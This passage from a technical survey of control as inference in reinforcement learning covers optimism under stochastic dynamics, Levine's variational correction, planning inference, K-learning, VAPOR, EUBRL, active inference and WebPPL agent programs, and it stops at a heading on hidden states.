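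The structure of the problem gives a stronger argument for the exponential. If each step has its own optimality variable, independent of the others given the states and actions, the likelihoods multiply. If a trajectory's likelihood must also depend only on its total reward, not on how that reward is spread over the steps, then any likelihood function that increases with the step's reward r must have the form c × exp(r/α). The constant c is equivalent to the harmless shift in reward described earlier. Cooper's linear rescaling, applied with a variable at every step, makes the likelihood depend on how the reward is spread, as the earlier example comparing 0.5 × 0.5 with 0.9 × 0.1 showed. The argument doesn't determine α, however, and a modeller can reject either requirement. Toussaint and Storkey's random stopping time avoids the exponential by testing for success only once.

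A single variable for the whole trajectory leaves much more freedom in choosing the likelihood. Okada and Taniguchi (2019), in *Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability of optimality be any increasing function of total reward and show that different functions correspond to different planning algorithms. Their examples are the exponential, the threshold, a function that rises linearly from the worst return to the best, and one that depends on how a trajectory ranks among those above a threshold. *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (2021) connects the exponential and the threshold through one adjustable parameter. Honda accepts that other likelihoods are possible but uses the exponential because it leads to a simple, practical procedure.

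A likelihood chosen for convenient algebra can still lead to poor decisions. Piray derived one decision rule exactly from an exponential likelihood and another, using several approximations, from a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. He tested both in simulated bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with noisy, drifting payoffs. He measured regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option, with later losses discounted. In a setting that mixed different levels of drift and noise, the exponential rule had a regret of 164, compared with 39 for the sigmoid rule and 59 for a rule that never explored.

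Piray attributes the exponential rule's failure partly to its inability to distinguish drift, which makes new observations worth having, from noise, which makes them less informative. A standard rule that also ignores this difference had a regret of only 47, so something else must contribute. The size of the exploration bonus probably does, since the exponential rule adds 20 times the variance of its prediction to each option's estimated payoff without scaling it down. The payoffs are random, so the result isn't evidence against the exponential in deterministic problems. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects more broadly that exponentiated reward doesn't give the true probability that an action is optimal.

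The exponential can be justified more independently as a model of imperfect choice. Rawat points out that the soft value function is identical to a formula in the economist Daniel McFadden's theory of discrete choice. In that theory, people pick the option they value most, but part of the value is hidden from the observer and varies as if at random. If the hidden part follows a particular bell-like distribution with a longer upper tail, the choice probabilities exactly match the soft policy's. Millidge notes that researchers have studied this pattern empirically in human and animal choices.

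This makes the model useful for inverse reinforcement learning, since a few poor choices don't rule out an otherwise plausible goal. An observer still can't infer the scale of the reward from choices alone, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged. A careful person with weak preferences can therefore look the same as a careless person with strong ones.

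## When the environment is random: optimism and its corrections

Control as inference has a problem when an action can have more than one result. Conditioning on success then changes both the probability that the agent took each action and the probability that the environment responded favourably. A planner needs only the first change. The second amounts to wishful thinking, because the agent cannot choose which result its action has. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) call this problem "optimistic inference" in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*

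### The risk-seeking backup

When results are random, the backward message for an action has to average over the states that may follow:

βₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′)

Taking logarithms, as in the deterministic case, gives the value of the action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′) / α)]

With α at 1, this is r + log E[exp V]. A planner that maximizes average return would use r + E[V]. Because the first formula averages exponentials, one very good outcome can dominate it even when the other outcomes are terrible and much more likely. Levine points out that an agent using this formula may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

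The optimistic value is never lower than the ordinary one, and the two are equal only if every possible next state has the same value. When those values vary little compared with α, the difference is roughly their variance divided by 2α.

The calculation also revises the environment's own probabilities. If every optimality variable from the next step onwards is "yes", the probability of the next state becomes:

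p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′) / Σ p(s″ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s″)

In a deterministic environment only one next state is possible, so there is nothing to revise.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with equal prior probabilities. The safe action always gives a reward of −2. The gamble gives 0 with probability 0.2 and −10 otherwise, so its average reward is −8. The temperature is 1.

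In 10,000 runs, the agent would take each action about 5,000 times. A safe run passes the optimality test with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, so about 677 safe runs pass. The gamble passes in all 1,000 runs where it wins and in practically none of the 4,000 where it loses, because exp(−10) is about 0.00005. The gamble therefore accounts for about 1,000 of the 1,677 runs that pass, which gives it a posterior probability of about 60% under exact inference.

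The corrected formula averages the gamble's rewards before taking the exponential. The gamble's weight is then exp(−8), or 0.0003, compared with 0.135 for the safe action, so the agent gambles about 0.25% of the time.

The exact posterior also gives a misleading forecast. Among the successful runs, the gamble wins 99.98% of the time and the average reward over both actions is −0.81. An agent that acts on this posterior actually earns −5.58 on average, compared with −2.01 for the corrected agent.

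Lowering the temperature usually brings the posterior closer to maximization, but here it makes the gamble more attractive:

| Temperature | Optimistic value of the gamble | Probability of gambling, exact | Probability of gambling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.05 | 38% | 35% |
| 1 | −1.61 | 60% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 92% | 0.0006% |

At a high temperature, the gamble's value is close to its true average of −8, but the agent chooses almost at random. Under exact conditioning, the same temperature sets both how random the agent's choices are and how optimistic it is about chance, so a designer can't reduce one without increasing the other.

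### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine explains the optimism by looking at what the exact posterior optimizes. Among all distributions q over trajectories, it has the highest value of:

E_q[total reward] − α × KL(actions under q ‖ action prior) − α × KL(dynamics under q ‖ true dynamics)

Here each KL term is the sum of the divergences at every step. The last term penalizes changes to the environment's probabilities, as if the agent could choose them. In the example, raising the chance of winning from 20% to 100% incurs a penalty of −log 0.2, or 1.61. With this penalty included, the gamble is worth −1.61, which is better than the safe option's −2.

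Levine's correction removes the option. It requires q to use the true transition probabilities and the true distribution over starting states, and lets only the policy vary. The last term is then zero, which leaves expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the action prior. Solving this problem backwards gives:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) is still the smooth maximum over actions, weighted by the action prior. With a uniform prior, this is Ziebart's causal-entropy recursion, apart from a constant at each step.

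The corrected policy comes from variational inference, which replaces a posterior with the closest member of a more limited family of distributions. Here the posterior is over trajectories, given the evidence that every optimality variable came out "yes", and the family contains the trajectory distributions that a policy could produce in the real environment. The closest member is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior, and finding it is the same as maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Conditioning would not produce this policy, because selecting successful runs also selects for the luck that helped them succeed.

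Usually the gap between the bound and the true log-probability is an error that a richer family would reduce. In the example, the log-probability of success is −1.79 and the best bound is −2.69, but closing this gap would bring the optimism back, because it requires letting q change the odds of the gamble. The restriction on q therefore encodes what the agent controls, which the evidence alone doesn't determine. Levine finds the departure from plain graphical models "a bit unsatisfying", though he notes that the same approach can handle other restrictions, such as a policy that sees only part of the state.

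Some later methods do not apply the correction. Sequence models that predict actions from a desired return can have the same optimism, while programs that run one inference inside another can avoid it.

### Planning as a separate type of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku put the competing calculations into one formula. Each is a search for the distribution q with the highest score:

score(q) = E_q[total reward] + (1/λ) × (E_q[Σ log p(s′ | s, a)] + entropy term)

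The positive number λ sets the attitude to risk. For a known starting state, the types of inference differ only in the entropy term, which is a sum over steps:

| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy counted at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The distribution over all runs | Next state and action together, given the state |
| Planning | The best policy | Next state, given the state and action |
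| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | The same as marginal inference, minus the entropy of the action |
| MAP | The single most probable run | None |

MAP ("maximum a posteriori") means most probable under the posterior. Marginal inference is the exact conditioning used in the previous examples, with λ = 1/α. Unlike planning inference, it rewards q for leaving the agent's actions random.

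A policy can do better than a fixed sequence of actions when the agent learns something along the way. Suppose a sign shows which of two doors is open, and each is equally likely. An agent with a policy can read the sign and always get through, whereas an agent following the best fixed sequence gets through half the time. Marginal MAP misses the better solution because it searches only over fixed sequences. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku prove that the best scores of planning, marginal MAP and MAP are equal when the environment is deterministic, so either can replace planning in that case.

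Planning inference doesn't automatically remove the optimism. Its entropy term combines with the log-probabilities of the transitions to give:

score(q) = E_q[total reward] − (1/λ) × KL(dynamics under q ‖ true dynamics)

The imagined dynamics can still differ from the true ones, but with a penalty proportional to 1/λ. When λ is 1, the gamble is again worth −1.61, and planning inference always picks it because random actions are no longer rewarded. It switches to the safe action only when λ falls below about 0.80. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku accept this, describing positive values of λ as risk-seeking and treating λ as a setting that users may want to adjust. As λ approaches zero, the penalty for changing the dynamics grows without limit, and the problem becomes ordinary maximization of expected reward.

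| Calculation | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| MAP, λ = 1 | 100% |
| Planning inference, λ = 1 | 100% |
| Exact conditioning, α = 1 | 60% |
| Levine's correction, α = 1 | 0.25% |
| Planning inference, λ approaching 0 | 0% |

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku also describe a more general objective in which λ controls risk and α separately controls the randomness of the policy. Exact conditioning sets α to 1/λ. Levine's correction keeps α fixed and lets λ approach zero, and so avoids the dilemma with the temperature.

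Nuijten and colleagues use the same change of entropy term in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as inference. They write it as a penalty on action entropy and say it turns the problem into maximizing expected reward. This holds only if the imagined dynamics match the true ones. Otherwise, the penalty makes the agent's choices less random but no less optimistic, as in the gamble. In three grid worlds, their full method did better than versions that left out either this penalty or the terms that encourage gathering information.

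### What happened as environments became more random

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku tested the types of inference on 5,000 random planning problems, which were small enough for most of the types to be computed exactly. They measured randomness on a scale from 0, where every transition is certain, to 1, where all next states are equally likely. For planning inference they used an approximation called value belief propagation, which passes local estimates between the parts of a large problem until the estimates agree. It can handle problems whose state has too many components to list every combination.

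In the most random environments, the approximation beat every other type of inference, even when those were computed exactly, at both estimating the best achievable result and choosing the next action. In nearly deterministic environments, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better, because their objectives are right there and they have no approximation error.

This experiment provides little evidence about gambles because each problem had a single all-or-nothing reward at the end. The policy with the highest average exponentiated reward was therefore also the one most likely to succeed, whatever the value of λ. The results do show that an agent that could react to events does worse when it plans with fixed sequences or random future actions.

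A second experiment more directly tested the inability to react. The agent could take a penalty to make its environment easier to handle without reacting. Value belief propagation left the environment alone and earned a reward of 1, while a planner based on marginal MAP took the penalty and earned 0.33.

The third experiment used six kinds of task from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems of each kind. Four were almost deterministic, and on those the new method was competitive with the best existing ones. The other two, Game of Life and a network-maintenance task called SysAdmin, had randomness scores of 0.18 and 0.23, and on those the method clearly beat a strong planner based on marginal MAP. None of the competition tasks was as random as the artificial problems on which planning inference had its largest advantage, so the evidence from independently designed tasks covers only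 mild randomness.

### Inferring a whole policy

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the optimism by inferring a policy instead of a trajectory. He considers deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, and gives each policy a probability based on its expected return J(π):

p(π) ∝ exp(J(π))

This posterior averages over the environment's randomness before taking the exponential, so a rare lucky run can't dominate. In the safe-or-gamble problem, it gives gambling a probability of 0.25%, the same as Levine's correction at a temperature of 1. Tolpin shows that the two methods agree on every one-step choice. They can differ when an agent may return to a state it has already visited.

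In his example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward and returns to the start with probability ρ, ending the episode otherwise. The only two deterministic policies are always taking the rewarding action, which has a return of 1, and never taking it, which has a return of 0 however often the agent loops. The posterior probability of the rewarding action is therefore e/(1 + e), or 0.73, for any ρ.

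An agent with an entropy bonus uses a different calculation. With α at 1, the value V of the start satisfies:

V = log(exp(ρV) + exp(1))

Writing x for exp(V) turns this into x = x^ρ + e, and the probability of the rewarding action is e/x. With ρ at 0.5, this probability is 0.55. With ρ at 0.9, x is about 12.26 and the probability drops to 0.22, because every return to the start lets the agent make another random choice and collect more entropy. The total value is then 2.51, of which expected reward contributes 0.74 and the entropy bonus 1.77.

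The bonus doesn't explain the whole difference. An agent that loops can still collect the reward later, so looping would be fairly attractive even without it. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty for departing from equal priors gives x = (x^ρ + e)/2 and raises the probability to 0.54. This is another case where leaving out the action prior favours longer runs. The probability at each visit also gives an incomplete picture of how much reward the agent earns:

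| Method, with ρ = 0.9 | Rewarding action at each visit | Reward collected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one policy from the posterior and keep to it | 0.73 | 73% |
| Draw a new action from the posterior at each visit | 0.73 | 96% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.22 | 74% |
| KL penalty from equal priors | 0.54 | 92% |

The agent with the entropy bonus wastes many steps but ends up with slightly more reward than one that commits to a single sampled policy. A sampled policy that loops will never take the rewarding action, while an agent that chooses again each time it returns to a state has more chances to take it. Tolpin defines his posterior over committed policies, but his program draws actions from the averaged rule, which can behave differently from a committed policy wherever states recur.

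Computing the posterior exactly would mean evaluating every policy, so Tolpin approximates it with variational sequential Monte Carlo. This method simulates several runs in parallel, copies those with high weights, drops those with low weights, and trains a neural network to propose better actions. Tolpin changed the method so that each run repeats its earlier action when it returns to a state, and runs that take the same action in the same state on the same visit get the same result.

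Without the second change, the program could copy a run because that run had been lucky. Tolpin showed this on a slippery grid where the shortest path to the goal passed a swamp. The learned policy mostly moved away from the swamp first when chance events were shared, but often took the dangerous short route when they were separate.

He then compared his method with soft actor-critic, using 25 training runs for each:

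- In Blackjack, the best possible average result per hand is −0.06. Policy inference scored −0.19 and soft actor-critic −0.32 at their default settings. Multiplying the rewards by 100 improved policy inference to −0.12, while lowering the temperature to 0.01 improved soft actor-critic to −0.08.
- In Triangle Tireworld, a driver has to reach a destination without getting stuck with a flat tyre. On the easiest problem tested, policy inference succeeded 47% of the time with the original rewards and 57% after Tolpin divided them by five. Soft actor-critic succeeded 58% of the time at a temperature of 1.
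- In Academic Advising, a student picks courses to complete a degree, and each course has a cost. On the first problem, policy inference had an average return of −65 and soft actor-critic −49. On the second, the averages were −99 and −107. Neither method reliably found useful policies beyond the three easiest problems.

In theory, larger rewards should move an exact posterior towards policies with higher expected returns, but in Tireworld the learned policy got worse. Tolpin attributes this to a posterior that is too sharply peaked. Soft actor-critic also got worse when he lowered its temperature by the same factor, which suggests that both programs had trouble finding a narrow peak.

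Tolpin doesn't claim that policy inference earns more reward, and he deliberately didn't tune soft actor-critic's temperature beyond trying a few variations. He argues that the size of a reward should express how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another, which makes the reward scale part of the task, as in control as inference. His implementation needs a simulator with a finite set of actions and states that can be recognized when revisited, because it must store every choice and chance event that the parallel runs share.

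## Whether reinforcement learning is really inference: the exploration critique

The planners described so far were given the probability and value of each result. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without this information and has to learn it by acting. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses a biased coin to distinguish this epistemic uncertainty from chance. More flips give a more precise estimate of the coin's bias, but the next flip stays as random as before.

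O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that control as inference ignores epistemic uncertainty. In an unknown environment, the relevant probability is the agent's belief that an action is the best one, given everything it has seen. The posterior from the optimality-variable model depends instead on exponentiated expected reward, so two actions with the same expected reward get the same probability, even if the agent knows one reward exactly and has never tried the other.

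### One unknown action

The first example is a repeated choice among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1, so none of them can be the best. After trying action 2 once, the agent knows which action is best.

If action 2 is bad, an agent that tries it earns 3 less than it would have from action 1. If action 2 is good, the agent earns 1 more on that choice and on every later one. So trying action 2 immediately is worthwhile for an agent that has more than three choices to make.

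Control as inference prescribes a Boltzmann policy here, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(expected reward / α). Suppose N is 102, the temperature α is 1 and the 100 inferior actions each pay 0.999. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0 and so a weight of 1, while the other 101 actions have a combined weight of about 274. The agent therefore chooses action 2 about 0.36% of the time, so the first trial takes about 275 choices on average. Nearly 99% of its choices go to the 100 actions already known to be inferior.

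In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs before each episode (here, a single choice) and takes the action that would be best in that world. In this example, it draws the world in which action 2 is good half the time, so on average it first tries action 2 on its second choice. It never takes any of the 100 inferior actions, because they aren't the best in either world.

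O'Donoghue and colleagues compare the methods by regret, this time without discounting later losses. Averaged over the two worlds, the lowest possible regret is 1.5, and Thompson sampling's is 2. They use soft Q-learning to represent control as inference, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature.

A planner achieves the lowest regret when it accounts for how each action would change its beliefs and its later choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that this makes reinforcement learning an inference problem from the start, without an invented optimality variable. Computing such a plan is difficult because the tree of possible actions, observations and updated beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Thompson sampling avoids the tree by using only the data collected so far.

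### K-learning

O'Donoghue's K-learning, which he first described in 2018, keeps the exponential but applies it before averaging over the agent's beliefs. For a one-step choice, the weight of an action changes as follows:

Soft Q-learning: exp(E[r(a)] / α)

K-learning: E[exp(r(a) / α)]

In a probabilistic program, this amounts to drawing the unknown reward inside the program, along with the action, before conditioning on optimality. The change matters most at low temperatures, as the same 102 actions show:

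| Temperature | Soft Q-learning tries action 2 | K-learning tries action 2 | Either method takes action 2 once it is known to pay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89% | 0.91% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.36% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

Soft Q-learning does not work well at any temperature in this table. At a temperature of 1, it rarely takes action 2 even after learning that action 2 is best. At 0.1, it needs about 2.2 million choices to try action 2 once. K-learning at 0.1 tries action 2 almost immediately and keeps taking it if the result is good.

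K-learning is optimistic in the same way as the planner that preferred a bad gamble to a safe action, but it is optimistic about what the agent doesn't know instead of about chance. Trying an unknown action shows whether the optimism was justified, whereas repeating a gamble doesn't improve its odds. The optimism is useful only if the agent can act on what it learns. If the agent had only one choice to make, trying action 2 would lose 1 on average, but K-learning at a temperature of 0.1 would still choose it.

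For longer tasks, the algorithm is soft Q-learning with one extra term:

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + σ²/(2αn) + Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, σ is a constant that scales the bonus, and p̄ is the average transition probability under the agent's beliefs. The agent computes V(s) and its policy as in soft Q-learning, with K in place of Q. The extra term is a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and it shrinks as n grows. Because the sum over next states is an ordinary average, the agent doesn't assume that random transitions will go in its favor.

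The bonus and the policy share one temperature. Lowering it makes the policy more decisive and the bonus larger, so the agent commits more firmly to trying things it hasn't learned yet. O'Donoghue proves that K-learning's average regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. Thompson sampling has a similar guarantee. Both guarantees are averages over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so they don't cover an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

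K-learning's policy only approximates the agent's belief about which action is best. In the example, the agent gives action 2 a 50% chance of being best, but the policy at the lowest temperature chooses it with 99% probability. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence from the true probabilities of optimality to the policy, which ensures that every action that might be optimal has some chance of being tried.

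### Consistent choices over many steps

Longer tasks raise a problem that correct beliefs about individual actions don't solve. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of L states. At each state before the last, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave the chain for a reward of 0. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by reaching it.

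| Method | Expected episodes to reach the last state |
|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | Grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| Sampling each action by its probability of being optimal | Grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 |

Soft Q-learning moves right about half the time at each state, so if the last state is 20 moves away, the algorithm reaches it in about one episode in a million.

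The second method fails just as badly, even though its probabilities are correct. Moving right is optimal at every state if the last state gives a reward of 1, and leaving is optimal at every state if it gives a reward of −1. Each action therefore has a 50% probability of being optimal at every state. An agent that samples a new action from these probabilities at each state will probably leave after a move or two, which isn't the best plan in either case.

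Tarbouriech and colleagues distinguish this action optimality from state-action optimality, which is the probability that the optimal policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. An agent that samples according to state-action optimality is equally likely to take either action at the first state. Once it has moved right, its actions so far are optimal only in the world with a reward of 1, so it keeps moving right. It needs two episodes on average, like Thompson sampling, which stays consistent by drawing one world and following its best policy throughout the episode.

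Drawing a new action at each visit helped in Tolpin's looping example, where the agent could try again. In the chain, the episode ends the first time the agent draws the action to leave.

### VAPOR

The probability of state-action optimality is usually too hard to compute. VAPOR, the method that Tarbouriech and colleagues propose, approximates it by solving an optimization problem. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that a policy reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. VAPOR looks for the values of λ that maximize:

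Σ λ(s, a) × [E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

The sum covers every step, and some policy must be able to produce λ in the environment. Here σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward for that state and action.

The second term in the brackets comes from a limit on how much the agent's estimate of the reward in state s could rise if it learned that the optimal policy takes action a there. Learning this would usually raise the estimate, but information theory limits the increase to σ√(−2 log P), where P is the probability the agent gave to that fact beforehand. The limit is 1.18σ when P is 0.5 and 3.03σ when P is 0.01. VAPOR replaces the unknown probabilities with λ and chooses the λ with the highest optimistic value. Every local maximum of this problem is also a global maximum, so standard solvers can find the best λ.

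Mathematically, this is the same as giving every state and action its own temperature. K-learning is close to a version of VAPOR in which all the temperatures must be equal. When the agent is certain about a reward, the bonus and the entropy term for that reward disappear. In control as inference with a fixed temperature, by contrast, the entropy bonus keeps the policy random even after the agent has nothing left to learn.

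Both groups of researchers tested their methods on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right every time. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well to larger grids but soft Q-learning didn't, whether the agent stored its estimates in a table or in a small neural network. In the later experiments, which used tables, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew.

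Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version, VAPOR-lite, on 57 Atari games. It adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and weights the policy's entropy by uncertainty, which it estimates from the disagreement among several neural networks. VAPOR-lite needed about half as many game frames as the same agent without an entropy bonus to match that agent's peak score, and about two thirds as many as a version with a fixed entropy bonus. The result supports directing exploration by uncertainty, but it doesn't test the full method, because VAPOR-lite sets its temperatures by a simple rule and leaves out the entropy of the states the agent visits.

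### Where the critique applies

Control as inference grew out of optimal control, which assumes that the controller knows the system. In a known system, the agent has no epistemic uncertainty about which action is best and only needs to calculate it. The posterior is then a tool for finding a policy, so it doesn't need to represent a belief. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept this use, noting that some standard reinforcement learning algorithms are equivalent to an inference problem whose probabilities are merely dummy variables.

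They also accept that algorithms from this framework can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, and are easy to implement and to combine with neural networks. For example, a robot that earns a little reward for every centimetre it moves forward can improve by making small random changes to what it already does. But on a broader set of test problems, soft Q-learning did significantly worse than Thompson sampling and K-learning on the tasks designed to test exploration.

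The critique most weakens the claim that control as inference supplies a natural exploration strategy. The entropy bonus in control as inference makes behaviour random everywhere, even among actions that the agent fully understands. This randomness can be enough to discover a reward one or two steps away, but not one that requires 20 correct moves in a row.

### Adding an uncertainty variable

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, keep exponentiated reward and add a second yes/no variable to each step, which indicates whether the agent is uncertain about it. They set the probability of "yes" to the agent's current epistemic uncertainty divided by its maximum possible value. Averaging over this variable gives a lower bound on the log-probability of optimality, which leads to a new reward:

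guided reward = (1 − P(uncertain)) × estimated reward + P(uncertain) × uncertainty

Most bonus methods add the uncertainty to the estimated reward. EUBRL also gives the estimate less weight when the uncertainty is high, since an estimate from little data may be wrong. If the maximum uncertainty is 1 and the estimated reward is 0.5, an uncertainty of 0.8 gives a guided reward of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, of which the estimate contributes only 0.10. With an uncertainty of 0.1, the guided reward is 0.46, and the estimate contributes 0.45 of it.

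Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, the method's regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee in the long run. They also prove that if the prior is wrong about which of two actions is better and has little uncertainty, the agent can keep taking the worse action indefinitely.

In experiments, EUBRL had a clear advantage over planning without a bonus but a smaller one over other bonus methods. In Chain, a standard test with five states, EUBRL earned an average of 3473 in 1,000 steps. Two earlier bonus methods earned 3465 and 3462, differences within the margin of error, while Thompson sampling earned 3158 and a planner without a bonus earned 3078. In a version of DeepSea with random rewards and transitions, EUBRL with a prior that encouraged exploration solved every run. All the tests had few enough states for a computer to list in full.

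Thompson sampling did worse on DeepSea in these experiments than in the earlier ones. Ma and Lee suggest that it keeps exploring unnecessarily when it has nearly finished learning. The measure of success may also matter, because Tarbouriech and colleagues counted the problem as solved once the agent had found the reward in 10% of its episodes.

EUBRL explores well because it rewards the agent for uncertainty. The probabilistic model is a way to derive that reward, and the new variable doesn't make the posterior a belief about which action is best.

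### Information-seeking in active inference

Active inference includes information-seeking in its planning objective, the expected free energy. A plan with a lower expected free energy is better:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence of the states the agent expects from those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the agent's observations would be if it knew the state and the environment's parameters. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about those parameters.

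Earlier methods usually minimized the expected free energy with specialized search procedures. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues derive it from ordinary variational inference by multiplying the agent's model by extra factors, which they call epistemic priors. One of these factors favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the parameters. The factors depend on the posterior that the agent is trying to compute, so they aren't priors in the usual sense, and the algorithm has to find a posterior consistent with the factors computed from it. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the factors to give the expected free energy. The derivation therefore shows that inference algorithms can minimize this objective, but it doesn't show that an agent should.

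They compared this method with two that have no information-seeking terms: marginal inference and the planning inference of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. The table gives the success rates:

| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Planning inference | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| With epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |

In the T-maze, the reward is in the left or right arm, and a cue below the junction shows which. Only the method with epistemic priors visited the cue, while the other two guessed. The Reactivity Maze adds a hidden goal and a cue to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' test of whether a planner can react to events. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and open a door, and it sees them as it moves around. The information-seeking terms made no difference there.

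In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues separate the effects of ambiguity and novelty. In their version of Frozen Lake, a scan permanently sharpens the agent's sensors. An older method without the novelty term matched the full method's 96% success rate, because reducing ambiguity was reason enough to scan. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is valuable before collecting it, but each check gives only one noisy reading. The full method retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks for an average reward of 4.01, while every other method went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. The experiments included no version with the information-seeking terms but without the correction for planning, so they don't show how much that correction adds.

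These comparisons leave out an agent that maximizes expected reward while planning over its own future beliefs. Such an agent would visit the cue in the T-maze without any bonus for information, because it could foresee choosing the correct arm afterwards. The methods without epistemic priors choose future actions without accounting for what the agent will have learned by then, so they assign no value to visiting the cue. The novelty term is a substitute for planning over beliefs that takes less computation, but it gives a bonus for learning about any unknown parameter, even one that doesn't affect the reward. A second cue that revealed the colour of a distant wall would have the same novelty as the cue that reveals the reward, if the model included the colour as an unknown with two equally likely values.

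## Writing agents and tasks as probabilistic programs

An agent that plans over its own future beliefs needs a description of what it knows now, how each observation would change that knowledge, and what it would do next. A probabilistic program can express all three because it can call any function, including one that runs another inference.

### The three parts of a task

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, build such agents step by step in WebPPL. They start with Tom, who wants pizza and can go to an Italian restaurant that serves it or a French one that doesn't. A program for his choice looks like this:

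```
var chooseRestaurant = function(start) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var choice = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french'])
    var meal = simulateDinner(start, choice)
    condition(meal === 'pizza')
    return choice
  })
}
```

The program has the same structure as chooseAction, the function that picked a button for Sally. Infer returns the distribution of choices among the runs that end in pizza. In all of those runs the agent chose the Italian restaurant, so that choice has probability 1.

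The task definition consists of the action prior (uniformDraw), the simulator (simulateDinner) and the condition. If Tom wants steak instead, the modeller changes only one word in the condition. The simulator can be any code that runs, so the modeller doesn't have to list the world's states and transition probabilities in a table.

### Averaging over luck

Tom's choice becomes harder if he cares about the quality of the meal, which varies from night to night. The table shows the probability of each quality, with its utility in brackets:

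| Restaurant | Bad (−10) | Good (6) | Spectacular (8) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.2 |
| French | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5.3 |

Conditioning on a spectacular meal sends Tom to the Italian restaurant 80% of the time, although its average is lower. Replacing the condition with a soft factor, which weights each run by the exponential of its utility, still sends him there 62% of the time because of the risk-seeking backup. Evans and colleagues avoid this by putting one inference inside another:

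```
outer inference:
    choice = draw a restaurant from the action prior
    value  = average utility of simulated dinners there    (inner inference)
    factor(value / temperature)
    return choice
```

The inner inference simulates good and bad dinners in their true proportions and returns the average. The outer inference applies its weight only after this averaging, so it cannot select lucky dinners. At a temperature of 1, Tom now goes to the Italian restaurant only 11% of the time.

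When there are several decisions in a row, the program uses two functions that call each other. One weights each action by its expected utility. The other computes that expected utility by simulating the action's result, asking the first function what the agent would do next, and adding up the utilities:

Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here U is the immediate utility, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the next action, drawn from the agent's own noisy policy. The agent therefore allows for its own future mistakes, but unlike Levine's corrected agent, it is not penalized for departing from the action prior. Under control as inference, the walker choosing between two gates went west, towards the best path, only 46% of the time. Under this recursion the walker goes west 61% of the time, because precise choices behind the west gate are no longer penalized.

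Evans and colleagues test the recursion on a hiker who can reach a mountain peak by a short route along the top of a steep hill or by a longer, safer one. In dry weather she takes the short route. When mud makes her slip sideways on one step in ten, her first move is towards the long route, because the inner inference includes the chance of falling. The program also computes what she should do in places she is trying to avoid, in case she slips into one.

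A direct implementation works through every possible trajectory, even though many pass through the same states. For an agent on a line that can move left, move right or stay, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 moves, but they reach only 441 combinations of position and time. Storing each result and reusing it makes the running time polynomial in the number of states and steps.

### Hidden states

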